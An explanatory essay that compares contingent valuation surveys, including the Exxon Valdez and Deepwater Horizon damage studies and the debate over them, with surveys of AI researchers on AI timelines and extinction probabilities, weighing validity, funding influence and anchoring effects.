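# Contingent valuation and surveys of AI researchers: which lessons carry over to timelines and extinction probabilities

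## What do contingent valuation surveys and surveys of AI researchers ask?

Contingent valuation is a survey method for putting a money value on things that have no market price, such as clean air, a wild river or a coastline free of oil. Researchers describe the thing to a sample of people and ask what they would pay to keep it. The economist S.V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the idea in 1947, and Robert Davis first used it in 1963, when he asked hunters and tourists what the Maine woods were worth to them. Surveys of AI researchers, which are much newer, ask people who build or study artificial intelligence when machines will match humans at their work, and how likely the result is to be a catastrophe.

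A typical question of each kind looks like this:

| To a household | To an AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Without extra escort ships for tankers, experts expect one large oil spill on this coast in the next ten years. The government could pay for ships that would prevent it. If the plan passes, your household will pay a one-off tax of $60. Would you vote for the plan or against it? | How likely do you think it is that future progress in AI will lead to human extinction, or to a loss of human power that is just as lasting and severe? Please give a probability. |

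The household question is invented, but its outline follows the study economists did for the State of Alaska after the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill. The other question paraphrases one from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs. In October 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the ESPAI question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which put an adapted version of the question to an audience at Harvard.

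### How votes become a value

A contingent valuation interview begins with a scenario. In a survey about preventing oil spills, for example, the interviewer describes the coast, the damage a spill would do, a plan to escort tankers with ships, and what will happen without the plan, often using maps and photographs. These details matter because people value the plan as they understand it. Someone who doubts that escort ships work is in effect voting on whether to pay for a worse plan.

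The interviewer then explains how people would pay. A tax is a better choice than a voluntary donation, because a person who cares about the coast may give nothing and hope that others will give enough. Under a tax, everybody pays, but only if the plan passes. Interviewers also remind people that money spent on the coast cannot be spent on anything else.

Early surveys often then asked an open question about how much people would pay. Few people face that question in daily life. Shoppers decide whether to accept a stated price, and voters accept or reject a measure as it stands. The usual design since the 1990s copies these choices. Researchers assign each household one price at random, and the household votes yes or no at that price. A yes at $60 shows only that the household would pay $60 or more. But because the prices are assigned at random, the groups that see different prices are alike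 on average, so the fall in yes votes from one price to the next shows how willingness to pay (the most a person would give up to obtain the good) varies across the population.

Suppose that 400 households take part, 100 at each of four prices.

| Price of the plan | Yes votes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| $10 | 80 |
| $30 | 60 |
| $60 | 40 |
| $120 | 10 |

If 80% would pay at least $10 and 60% would pay at least $30, then 20% have a willingness to pay somewhere between the two. By the same subtraction, 20% fall between $30 and $60, 30% fall between $60 and $120, and 10% would pay $120 or more. The remaining 20% would not pay even $10. A cautious analyst counts every household at the bottom of its band:

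(0.2 × $0) + (0.2 × $10) + (0.2 × $30) + (0.3 × $60) + (0.1 × $120) = $38

For a population of a million households, preventing the spill is then worth at least $38 million.

The votes show that the keenest tenth of households would pay at least $120 each, but they set no upper limit. Counted at $120 each, those households add $12 to the average. If they would really pay $1,000 each, they add $100. An analyst who wants a best estimate rather than a minimum draws a smooth curve through the four points. The average then depends heavily on the curve's shape above $120, a range the votes did not cover. The median, however, lies between $30 and $60 whatever the keenest tenth would pay.

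### Why ask at all?

Economists can estimate part of a coast's value without a survey. Anglers and swimmers spend money and time to get there, and economists can use those amounts to estimate what the visits are worth to them. House prices near the beach provide similar information.

A person in Kansas who will never see Alaska may still care whether oil covers its shore. Economists call this non-use value, the value people place on a thing apart from any use they make of it, because they want it to exist or want later generations to have it. The person in Kansas buys no ticket and makes no trip from which an economist could infer a price. Nor could anyone sell the continued existence of a clean coast, since people who refused to pay would still have it. After an American court allowed public authorities to claim lost non-use value from polluters, surveys were the obvious way to estimate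 it.

People who want to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe face a similar problem. Humanity has not gone extinct before, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Three survey projects have instead asked people for their estimates.

### Three surveys about AI

AI Impacts runs ESPAI among people who publish AI research. For the 2023 round, it wrote to around 20,000 authors from six leading venues, and 2,778 of them took part between 5 and 24 October. Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions, so that the survey could cover many topics and stay short. On timing, respondents gave three pairs of years and probabilities, for instance a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future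 of AI*). The averaged curve reaches 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2022 survey, that date was 2060. For the full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, the 2023 curve reaches 50% in 2116. Grace and colleagues call the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates surprising.

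*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both steps in this calculation require judgement. An economist fitting a curve to yes votes also has to use judgement, but at a different stage. Each household supplies only one point, so the economist can fit a curve only to all the households together. An ESPAI respondent supplies three points, which is enough to fit a curve for that person, although the far end of the curve may lie well beyond any of their answers.

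AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its leader, Katja Grace, wrote in the organization's *FAQ* on the survey's method, dated October 2025, that the results were "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares 241 language models with human researchers, still used the 2023 answers for the researchers. The familiar ESPAI figures are therefore three years old and come from researchers who answered within a year of ChatGPT's launch.

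The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 experts on AI or other global risks and 89 superforecasters, people selected for their accurate record on short-run forecasting questions. They forecast alone, then argued in teams and revised their numbers over several months. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of individual answers from superforecasters and domain experts ranged from less than one in a million to 37%.

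Since 2025 the same institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks its members new questions in repeated waves. The panel includes computer scientists, staff of AI companies, economists and policy specialists, and the institute also puts the questions to superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, defined a catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" that it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work.

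These numbers don't show which group is the most worried, because the questions differ. The LEAP event could leave nine-tenths of humanity alive, and its probabilities are conditional on a stated pace of progress. The ESPAI question has no end date and counts permanent disempowerment along with extinction. Only the XPT figures refer to extinction alone by a fixed year.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the respondents to a newer survey of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This result concerns what researchers want rather than what they expect, so it is closer to the household's vote on escort ships than to the ESPAI figures above. A contingent valuation survey, however, would have attached a cost to the slowdown.

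### Four kinds of validity

Economists classify their tests of contingent valuation surveys by terms borrowed from psychology. Each term refers to a different reason to believe or doubt that a survey measures what its designers intended.

A survey has content validity if its questions and procedure are clear, complete and suited to what it is meant to measure. An oil-spill survey lacks content validity if people vote yes to punish the oil company, when the researchers wanted to measure the value of the coast. AI Impacts checked for such misunderstandings by having test respondents talk aloud as they worked through ESPAI. In LEAP, the problem was in the reporting. One question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would judge, in 2030, that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as the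 probability that the scenario would happen. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, the institute restored the original wording after criticism. A forecast of what other people will say may be a reasonable proxy for a forecast of the event, but readers need to know which of the two they are reading.

A survey has construct validity if its answers are consistent with theory. In contingent valuation, fewer households should vote yes as the price rises, as happens in the example above, and people should be willing to pay more to protect more of the coast. For AI forecasts, some of the requirements come from probability theory. A catastrophe that happens by 2050 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 cannot be lower. The LEAP medians meet this requirement, rising from 1% by 2030 to 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 under rapid progress. The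 test is lenient because a forecaster who fills in all the dates together can easily keep the probabilities in order.

Convergent validity requires that different methods of measuring the same thing agree. Davis compared his survey answers from the Maine woods with an estimate based on what visitors spent on travel, and found that the two agreed well. ESPAI allows a rough version of this comparison, because AI Impacts asked researchers both for dates and for how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Projecting that pace forward without acceleration gave a median of 19 more years, compared with 24 years until a 50% chance of HLMI in the direct answers. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates are not independent, because both rest on the impressions of the same group of researchers.

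The most demanding kind is criterion validity, which requires the answers to match an outside standard that everyone accepts as the truth. In contingent valuation, the standard is what people do with real money, so researchers offer some people an actual purchase, offer others the same purchase hypothetically, and compare the results. For AI surveys, the standard is what happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists predicted the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the best AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. Anyone can check that forecast against measurements published by the evaluation organisation METR. METR added a powerful new model to its benchmark on 8 May, while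 the survey was still open, so late respondents may have known more than early ones. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because nobody would be left to compare them with the event.

### Numbers that respondents had never worked out

The hunters in Davis's survey had visited the woods and paid to get there. A household facing the oil-spill vote has probably never put a price on a distant coast and must come up with one during the interview. Many AI researchers are in a similar position when they answer survey questions about extinction. ESPAI respondents rated how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, from "very little" to "a great deal", and only 10.3% chose "a great deal". Among those who chose "a little" or "very little", which meant that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median probability of extinction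 or similar disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

AI Impacts uses this result to show that the headline figure does not come from worried researchers being more likely to respond, and it is good evidence for that. It is weaker evidence that 5% is a considered judgement, because the median is also compatible with two other explanations. Moderate concern may be so common in the field that a researcher can pick it up without much reflection. Or 5% may be a convenient way to write "unlikely, but I would not rule it out", and the same person might have put 1% or 10% on another day.

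AI researchers still face this difficulty despite knowing the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists experts' direct knowledge of technical progress as a strength of surveying them. But Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that will shape AI's future.

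In a good contingent valuation survey, much of the interview describes the coast, the ships and the tax, so people have details to consider when they vote. ESPAI takes about 15 minutes to cover all its topics. Its basic extinction question is one sentence long, and respondents have to imagine for themselves how the catastrophe might happen before estimating its probability.

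## Why did economists dispute contingent valuation, and where does the dispute stand?

Economists usually infer what people want from what they buy. Surveys about hypothetical purchases fit badly with that practice, and the economists who ran them knew it. Banzhaf (2016) writes in *Constructing markets* that they were self-evidently constructing their observations, while their colleagues merely observed.

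Criticism of contingent valuation was mild for a long time. John Whitehead, an economist who later advised the State of Florida on the BP oil spill, gives an insider's history in *They doth protest too much, methinks* (2024). He recalls that a critical, government-funded book from 1986 mostly looked for conditions under which the surveys would be more accurate. The criticism became harsher after 1989, when a court ruling and an oil spill meant that billions of dollars depended on the survey answers.

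### The ruling and the spill

In 1986 the US Department of the Interior issued rules that counted lost non-use value in what polluters owe the public for damaged natural resources. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court upheld the inclusion of non-use value, provided that it could be reliably measured. A polluter would therefore owe nothing for non-use value if surveys, the only way to measure it, were unreliable.

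In March of the same year, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound, spilling over 250,000 barrels of crude oil and fouling 1,300 miles of shoreline (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao 2012, *From Exxon to BP*). The State of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation study, and a team including the economists Richard Carson and Michael Hanemann estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another spill like it. The questionnaire was 39 pages long, plus 14 pages of maps and photographs.

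Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, compares this result with an estimate by Jerry Hausman and two co-authors that the spill had cost $4 million in lost recreation in the Sound. The two figures measure different losses, so they don't conflict. By these figures, almost all of the public's loss was non-use value.

Alaska shared the results with Exxon, and the two sides settled for about $3 billion, by Carson's estimate. The settlement's closeness to the survey's figure is weak evidence that the survey was right, because about $2 billion of the total was Exxon's spending on cleaning up and restoring the coast, and only $1 billion was damages for natural resources. A judge also never decided whether the survey could establish the public's loss, which Carson lists among the main issues a trial would have had to resolve.

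The prevention plan in the questionnaire turned out to be practical. The Coast Guard adopted a version of it, and by 2012 escort tugs had taken control of tankers in the Sound four times.

### Exxon's conference and the government's panel

Exxon hired its own economists. After the settlement, it held a conference on the research it had sponsored for the case, and Hausman edited the resulting volume, *Contingent valuation* (1993). One chapter is about whether sympathy is an economic value, and another reports experiments on whether the surveys measure preferences. Critics most often cited one study's finding that people offered about as much to save 2,000 birds from oil as to save 200,000. According to Carson, the conference's overall conclusion was that contingent valuation was unreliable.

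The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write new rules on oil spill damages under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, so it appointed a panel of six to assess the dispute over contingent valuation. The Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow chaired the panel. Arrow also has a chapter in Hausman's volume.

In *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993) accepted much of the criticism. They expected hypothetical questions to overstate what people would pay, and they found the bird result hard to reconcile with consistent choices. But they rejected the claim that the surveys contain no useful information. They concluded that a well-conducted study could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process" of assessing damages.

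That was a modest standard. The panel thought a good survey was about as reliable as market research on products that do not yet exist, or as other estimates of damages. Firms act on that research, and courts accept those estimates even though they are far from exact. Judges and juries would hear both sides argue over the number and would weigh it with other evidence.

The panel also attached conditions to its verdict, saying that researchers should interview people in person, ask them to vote on a stated price, remind them of other uses for their money, and prefer the lower estimate wherever the design or analysis was ambiguous. It put the burden of proof on the survey's designers and would call the findings unreliable if many people refused to take part, if respondents misunderstood the task or disbelieved the scenario, or if their answers depended too little on the size of the damage.

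According to Carson, these recommendations largely followed the Exxon Valdez study, with the major exception of a scope test, in which separate groups value a smaller and a larger amount of the same good. But Arrow and colleagues complained that the Alaska team had not tested well enough whether respondents believed what the interviewers told them about the coast's recovery, and had not yet made its report and data available to other scholars.

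### What would count as proof?

In 1994 the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* published the case for each side, with an overview by Paul Portney, who had sat on the NOAA panel. Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, argued that because survey answers can't be compared with market outcomes, they must at least be consistent with one another. They gave most weight to the adding-up test, which requires that what people would pay for one good, plus what they would pay for a second once they had the first, equal what they would pay for both together. They knew of no survey that had passed this test, and concluded that the method was unfit both for damage assessment and for weighing the costs and benefits of policies.

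Hanemann defended the method in *Valuing the Environment through Contingent Valuation* (1994). Defenders held that the quality of the survey was decisive, since inconsistent answers to a hasty questionnaire are weak evidence of what a careful one could achieve. Diamond and Hausman had anticipated this reply, noting that when a survey failed, proponents concluded that the survey had been poorly done.

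The same journal published more on the subject in 2012. In 1994 Hausman had thought contingent valuation dubious, while his co-author Peter Diamond thought it hopeless. In another article titled *Contingent Valuation*, Hausman (2012) concluded that Diamond had been right. Respondents still said they would pay more than they actually would, demanded far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and gave answers that depended too little on how much of the good was on offer. Hausman thought this last problem the hardest to solve, and believed that respondents often had no stable preferences to report and were making up their answers. He wanted the surveys to have no weight in public decisions until researchers had solved these problems.

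He also objected to how the defenders argued. Again and again, a new study would appear with claims of better methods, critics would find it inconsistent, and its supporters would blame that particular study. This is a serious objection, because if every failure is put down to bad practice, no result can count against the method. The defenders can answer it only by specifying in advance what makes a survey good and then accepting the results of surveys that qualify. The NOAA panel's conditions were an attempt to specify this in advance.

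Carson took the opposite view in the same issue. He accepted that survey answers often break the rules of simple economic models, but said that people's purchases do too. Suppose someone would pay at most $50 to protect a forest but would want $500 to agree to its loss. Hausman counted such gaps against the surveys, since they leave policymakers unsure which figure to use. Carson replied that economic theory predicts a large gap for public goods with no close substitute, and that experiments with real transactions find similar gaps. This is a good answer to the charge that surveys are unusually flawed, but it is less help to policymakers who have to choose between the two figures.

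The two men also disagreed about what would happen without surveys. Carson thought officials would in effect value the coast's existence at zero, which was "never likely to be the right choice". Hausman thought that Congress could decide, or that experts appointed through the government or the courts could calculate the cost of restoring the damaged environment. Carson objected that one such expert method, habitat equivalency analysis, measures habitat and is not directly tied to what the public has lost. Taken to an extreme, it would allow someone to destroy all the wetlands in San Francisco Bay and make up for it with prairie in Nebraska. Better survey experiments could not have settled this disagreement, because the value of a survey depends partly on the alternative. A rough estimate may be better than zero and still be worse than a sound calculation of restoration costs.

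Kling and colleagues reviewed the research done between the Exxon and BP spills in the issue's third article. They judged the method by several criteria of validity, whereas Hausman had said he would not change his mind unless it passed one particular test. Carson cites their assessment that survey results compare quite favourably with actual votes on ballot measures. Whitehead, who commented on a draft, found the review balanced and concluded from it that the method has "plenty of warts" but can provide useful information.

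Whitehead and three other economists then replied to Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?* (Haab, Interis and colleagues, 2013). They said that he had reviewed the literature selectively, and they argued against his claims. They wanted only to show that the debate was still open, whereas Carson had written that research had resolved the big issues in the method's favour or traced them to quirks of behaviour that also appear in markets.

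### Deepwater Horizon

In April 2010 BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and the federal government commissioned a new survey. Kerry Smith said in an interview posted by the W. P. Carey School of Business (2017) that he and his co-authors worked on it for NOAA as part of a damage assessment. His co-authors included Carson and Hanemann, from the Exxon Valdez team.

Bishop, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets*, asked a nationally representative sample about a programme to prevent another such spill, funded by additional taxes on households. They designed the survey so that respondents would have enough information, understand the text and pictures, find the programme plausible, and weigh the importance of preventing the injuries against the money they would pay. They also tested the answers and reported that they were consistent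 with the choices economists expect in real transactions. The results supported spending at least $17.2 billion on prevention, or roughly $150 for each American household.

The safeguards respond directly to the NOAA panel's worries about misunderstanding and disbelief. They would not necessarily satisfy Hausman, because answers can pass some tests of rational choice and still fail the adding-up test. As in the Exxon Valdez case, the parties settled before a court could rule on the survey. They settled in 2015, two years before *Science* published the results.

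In 2017 the economists Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train published a book critical of contingent valuation and related survey methods. Whitehead reports that BP funded every chapter except one by McFadden. One chapter, *Legal obstacles for contingent valuation methods* (2017), concludes that courts have not accepted the method and are unlikely to do so, and that the federal rules on natural resource damages strongly disfavour it. BP's funding is a reason for caution, but the history of the two great spills fits the chapter's account, since both surveys may have influenced a negotiation and neither led to a judgment.

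Contingent valuation has always been used more for policy analysis than for lawsuits. Carson points out that most estimates are used to compare the costs and benefits of public policies. By 2012, researchers had carried out thousands of studies in more than 130 countries, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had used the method to estimate the benefits of the Clean Water Act. When an agency compares policies, there is also no defendant who could lose billions of dollars and so has a strong reason to pay experts to find fault with the survey.

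### What did the research settle?

Experiments narrowed some of the disputes. In the early 1990s a critic could plausibly suspect that answers never respond properly to the amount of a good. By 1997 Carson had found 30 split-sample tests in which they did respond, so insensitivity is not inevitable. Economists then argued about whether the response is large enough, which is harder to settle because economic theory rarely specifies how large it should be. Both sides also came to accept that purely hypothetical questions tend to inflate answers, but they still disagree about surveys that respondents expect to influence policy.

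The dispute over adding up continued into the 2020s. In 2015 William Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Train reported that answers in a new survey failed the test. Whitehead objected that the data were too poor to support that conclusion. For example, the share of people voting yes sometimes rose as the price went up. In 2020 the three replied that his critique contained 12 mistakes. Whitehead conceded one, a faulty test of statistical significance, and in 2024 he published a new calculation that put the value of the whole programme between $234 and $2,062. That range includes the $1,114 he got by adding up the parts.

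Whitehead concludes, fairly, that the data do not show a failure to add up, but the range is so wide that it would be compatible with almost any result. The survey was too imprecise to support or discredit the method. More than twenty years after Diamond and Hausman made adding up the central test, the two sides were still arguing over whether a particular survey was good enough to count as evidence.

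### How money shaped the research

Governments use contingent valuation surveys to claim damages from companies, so both have a financial interest in whether the surveys look reliable. Exxon and BP paid for much of the criticism. Carson, who defends the method, discloses that he led the economic part of the government's Exxon Valdez assessment and has worked for public agencies for 30 years. Whitehead remembers that some economists seemed fairly optimistic about contingent valuation before the Exxon spill and became extremely negative once Exxon funded them. He is one participant, and he sides with the defenders. Even if his memory is accurate, the evidence may have changed those economists' minds, or Exxon may have picked people who already had doubts.

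Litigation also kept research hidden. Whitehead's team finished its report for Florida in 2012, but the state did not let the team release the results until November 2015. He recalls that economists argued about unpublished studies at conferences in the early 1990s. In *Fraught with Controversy*, Maas and Svorenčík (2017) use the Exxon Valdez case to examine the work experts do for lawsuits, which mostly stays out of public view.

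Yet a hostile critic can find real problems. Whitehead and three colleagues estimated in 2014 that the BP spill had cost recreational anglers $585 million, using a model of fishing trips rather than contingent valuation. Train, whose other work BP had funded, telephoned three of the four with objections that he thought serious enough for them to withdraw the paper. They refused, but they published a correction with a best estimate of $78 million, almost nine-tenths lower. Whitehead regards the original fault as an oversimplification.

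Peer review, as well as money, influenced what was published. Whitehead submitted a paper showing that his survey passed a scope test under some statistical assumptions and failed it under others. A referee called this analysis "nonsense", so the published version included only a specification that passed. Desvousges, Mathews and Train later counted the paper as a pass in their review of the literature. Carson sees a similar problem in studies that compare surveys with actual behaviour. The published ones tend to report either close agreement or a very large gap, which suggests to him that economists have two sets of expectations and that each camp can pick the results that support its view.

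As a partial remedy, Arrow and colleagues had proposed that, where possible, both sides in a lawsuit approve a survey's critical features before anyone ran it and settle remaining disagreements by arbitration or experiment. Critics would then have to name their objections before they knew whether the result favoured them.

### Who has an interest in AI risk surveys?

The stakes around surveys of AI researchers are less direct. No company owes more in damages when the ESPAI median rises, so none has Exxon's reason to fund a rival research programme. Critics usually complain that the survey's organisers might want results that support their funders' views, and might subtly adjust the design to get them.

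Katja Grace, who leads the survey, agrees that funding is generally a reasonable concern, but in the AI Impacts FAQ she gives two reasons to doubt that it matters here. First, money for such work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little need to please anyone. Second, much of the survey's money goes to paying about 2,000 respondents $50 each, so that more of them answer and bias is reduced. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on removing a bias and then feel obliged to put it back. She admits that someone who only wanted to look unbiased might do the same, but says this does not resemble how her team makes decisions.

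This is a reasonable answer to the charge of deliberate rigging, but it does less to rule out funders' influence over which questions researchers ask. If surveys about extinction are easy to fund, there may be more of them than of surveys about other effects of AI, even if everybody involved is honest. Exxon could likewise shape the debate over contingent valuation by choosing which weaknesses to study, without asking any economist to falsify a result.

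Grace has some evidence on whether a sponsor's name affects who takes part. In 2022 she varied the names and logos on her invitations, including those of the University of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation known for its concern about AI risk. Some invitations had no logo. The logos made no systematic difference to the response rate. She cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation to get more replies.

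Respondents also have a stake in the answers. Many of them build AI for a living, and high estimates of the danger could encourage regulation that restricts their work. But belief that AI will be immensely powerful can attract investment and prestige. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was at least 5% among both industry and university researchers. This is mild evidence that commercial employment does not determine the answer, although university researchers may also depend on the field's success.

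Grace's case for running the survey resembles Carson's case against "no number". She argues that AI policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. But her use of the figures requires less accuracy than Alaska's did. She describes them as rough estimates that should often prompt closer study, while Alaska's figure was part of a claim for damages. If the true value of preventing the spill had been a fifth of the estimate, the public's claim would have been billions of dollars too high. If the true probability of an AI catastrophe is a fifth of ESPAI's estimate, or 1% instead of 5%, it would still justify the further study Grace wants but might change the case for a costly measure such as halting AI development.

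## Is a probability of catastrophe the same kind of answer as a willingness to pay?

A household that says it would pay $60 for escort ships is reporting a preference. It may be wrong about whether it would really pay the tax, or about what the ships can do, but no fact about Alaska makes $60 a more correct answer than $20. A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% is reporting a belief about whether it will happen, and that belief can be inaccurate.

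A single outcome rarely settles whether a probability estimate was accurate. A catastrophe would not prove that 5% was too low, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Over many forecasts, though, the events that a person rates at 5% should happen about one time in twenty. If half of them happen, the person's estimates were too low, even if they were sincere.

The purpose of a contingent valuation survey is to learn what households would really pay. Even if a survey of AI researchers accurately records how likely they think a catastrophe is, its readers still have to judge whether those beliefs are reliable.

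The two kinds of answer also differ in whether disagreement implies error. If one household would pay $10 and another $200, both can be right, and the total value of the coast includes both amounts. But if two researchers with much the same evidence give probabilities of 0.1% and 50%, at least one has judged badly. Katja Grace acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that the answers vary so widely that individual experts must be fairly inaccurate on average, though she adds that the group's combined judgement could still be good.

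### What consistency can prove

Suppose someone would pay $50 to clean up one lake but only $60 to clean up ten. These answers could be consistent with economic theory. One clean lake may be enough for swimming, the other nine may be close substitutes for it, or the person may have little money left after the first $50.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, doubt that such excuses explain real survey answers. The amounts are usually too small to strain a household's budget, and reminding people about substitutes hardly changes what they offer to pay. They also point out that if lakes were such close substitutes, polluters could satisfy the public's demand for clean lakes in Ontario by cleaning a small subset of them. These are good reasons to distrust the excuses in practice, but a person who wants one clean lake and cares little about the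 rest has made no mistake.

Probabilities are more constrained than willingness to pay. If two events can't both happen, the chance that one or the other happens is the sum of their separate chances, so an event can't be less likely than one of its parts. A forecaster might give a 30% chance of rain on Saturday but only a 20% chance of rain at any time that weekend. At those odds she should be willing to buy for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if it rains on Saturday, and to sell for $20 a ticket that pays $100 if it rains on either day. If she makes both trades, she loses $10 if the weekend is dry. She also loses $10 if it rains on Saturday, because she collects $100 on one ticket and pays out $100 on the other. If it rains only on Sunday, she loses $110. Her tastes and income can't make it reasonable to hold both beliefs.

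The rule fixes the order of two probabilities but not how far apart they must be. A researcher who gives 5% for a catastrophe within a hundred years and 5% for a catastrophe at any time is consistent if she places nearly all the danger in the coming century.

Passing a consistency test also proves less about a belief than about a preference. A survey of households' willingness to pay needs little more than consistent and honest answers, but AI researchers could give such answers about extinction and still be off by a factor of a thousand. One researcher might put the chance of extinction at 0.001% by 2050 and 0.002% by 2100, while another says 40% and 60%. Each researcher's answers are consistent, but the two sets cannot both be close to the truth.

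### Do people have a value to report?

Economists usually assume that a preference exists before anyone asks about it. Many psychologists, notably Paul Slovic, think that people often construct one while they answer, out of whatever the question brings to mind. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) says that most researchers take a middle position, that consumers construct their preferences when they are new to a choice.

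Kahneman and colleagues argue that the willingness to pay people state in a contingent valuation survey expresses an attitude, a feeling for or against something that varies in strength and that people can also express with a frown, a donation or a mark on a rating scale. Kahneman and Ritov had shown 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum short descriptions of public problems, such as pollution that threatened the peregrine falcon, each with a proposed remedy. Some visitors said what they would pay. Others rated the problem's importance, their political support for the remedy, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The four methods ranked the 37 problems in much the same order. The dollar ranking's correlations with the other three ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, compared with a reliability of only 0.87 for the dollar ranking itself.

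An economist could accept all of this, since people ought to pay more to solve problems they think important, but a second result is harder to explain. The researchers paired ecological problems with public health problems. Among people who stated different amounts for the two, only 41% offered more for public health. When other people had to choose which of the two programmes to keep, 66% of their choices were for public health. Kahneman and colleagues explain that people judge a problem on its own against others of its kind. Damage to coral reefs seems serious for an ecological problem, while a rise in one cancer among the elderly seems minor for a public health problem. The belief that human health should come first affects people's answers only when they see the two together. If the respondents had held a settled ranking, changing the question should not have reversed it.

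Dollar answers were also a noisy measure of the feeling. Differences between the problems accounted for 4% of the variation in dollar answers, compared with 8% to 16% for the ratings. The paper compares the task to rating how loud a sound is when nobody has defined what 10 means. Two people who care equally about a problem may therefore write $20 and $200.

The probability scale has fixed ends, which helps, but near zero it has some of the same trouble as willingness to pay. "Very unlikely" could mean 1%, 0.1%, or one in a million, and few researchers have practice telling these apart. Two people with the same degree of unease could give answers that differ by a factor of a hundred. If so, surveys may be better for learning which AI risks researchers think most likely than for learning how likely any of them is.

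### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) suggests that made-up values can look like real ones. In one of its experiments, 55 business students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They first said whether they would buy each one for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. The purchases could be real, under a procedure that made honesty the best strategy. Students whose digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they seemed to know which product they preferred without knowing what either was worth to them.

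In a later experiment, students heard a sample of an unpleasant noise and then named the payment they would want for listening to more of it. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted 60 cents on average, and those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer, but the gap between them persisted over nine rounds. In another version, students in groups of six to eight bid against one another to be paid for listening. Bids converged within each group, but groups that had started from a high number stayed far above those that had started from a low one.

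A researcher who picks 2045 almost at random as the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) can easily put the 10% date before it and the 90% date after it. The orderly sequence of dates doesn't show that 2045 was a considered choice. Agreement among AI researchers is also poor evidence that a number is right if they came to agree by hearing one another's estimates.

It is unclear how far to trust the original experiments, because attempts to repeat them have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the product experiment with small changes and found very weak anchoring effects, and none when they used lotteries. Three economists reported that they had failed to reproduce the noise experiment, but Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*,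 a post on the blog Data Colada, argued that the new results were entirely consistent with the old. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, ran new versions of the product experiment with 392 students and found strong effects, near the middle of the range from earlier studies.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) pooled 53 studies and estimated an average correlation of 0.27 between the starting number and the stated value, or 0.21 where the starting number was openly random. A correlation of 0.21 means that the random number accounts for about 4% of the variation in answers, compared with 27% for the keyboard in the original experiment. Irrelevant numbers do affect people's valuations, but the students who offered three times as much as their classmates were an extreme case.

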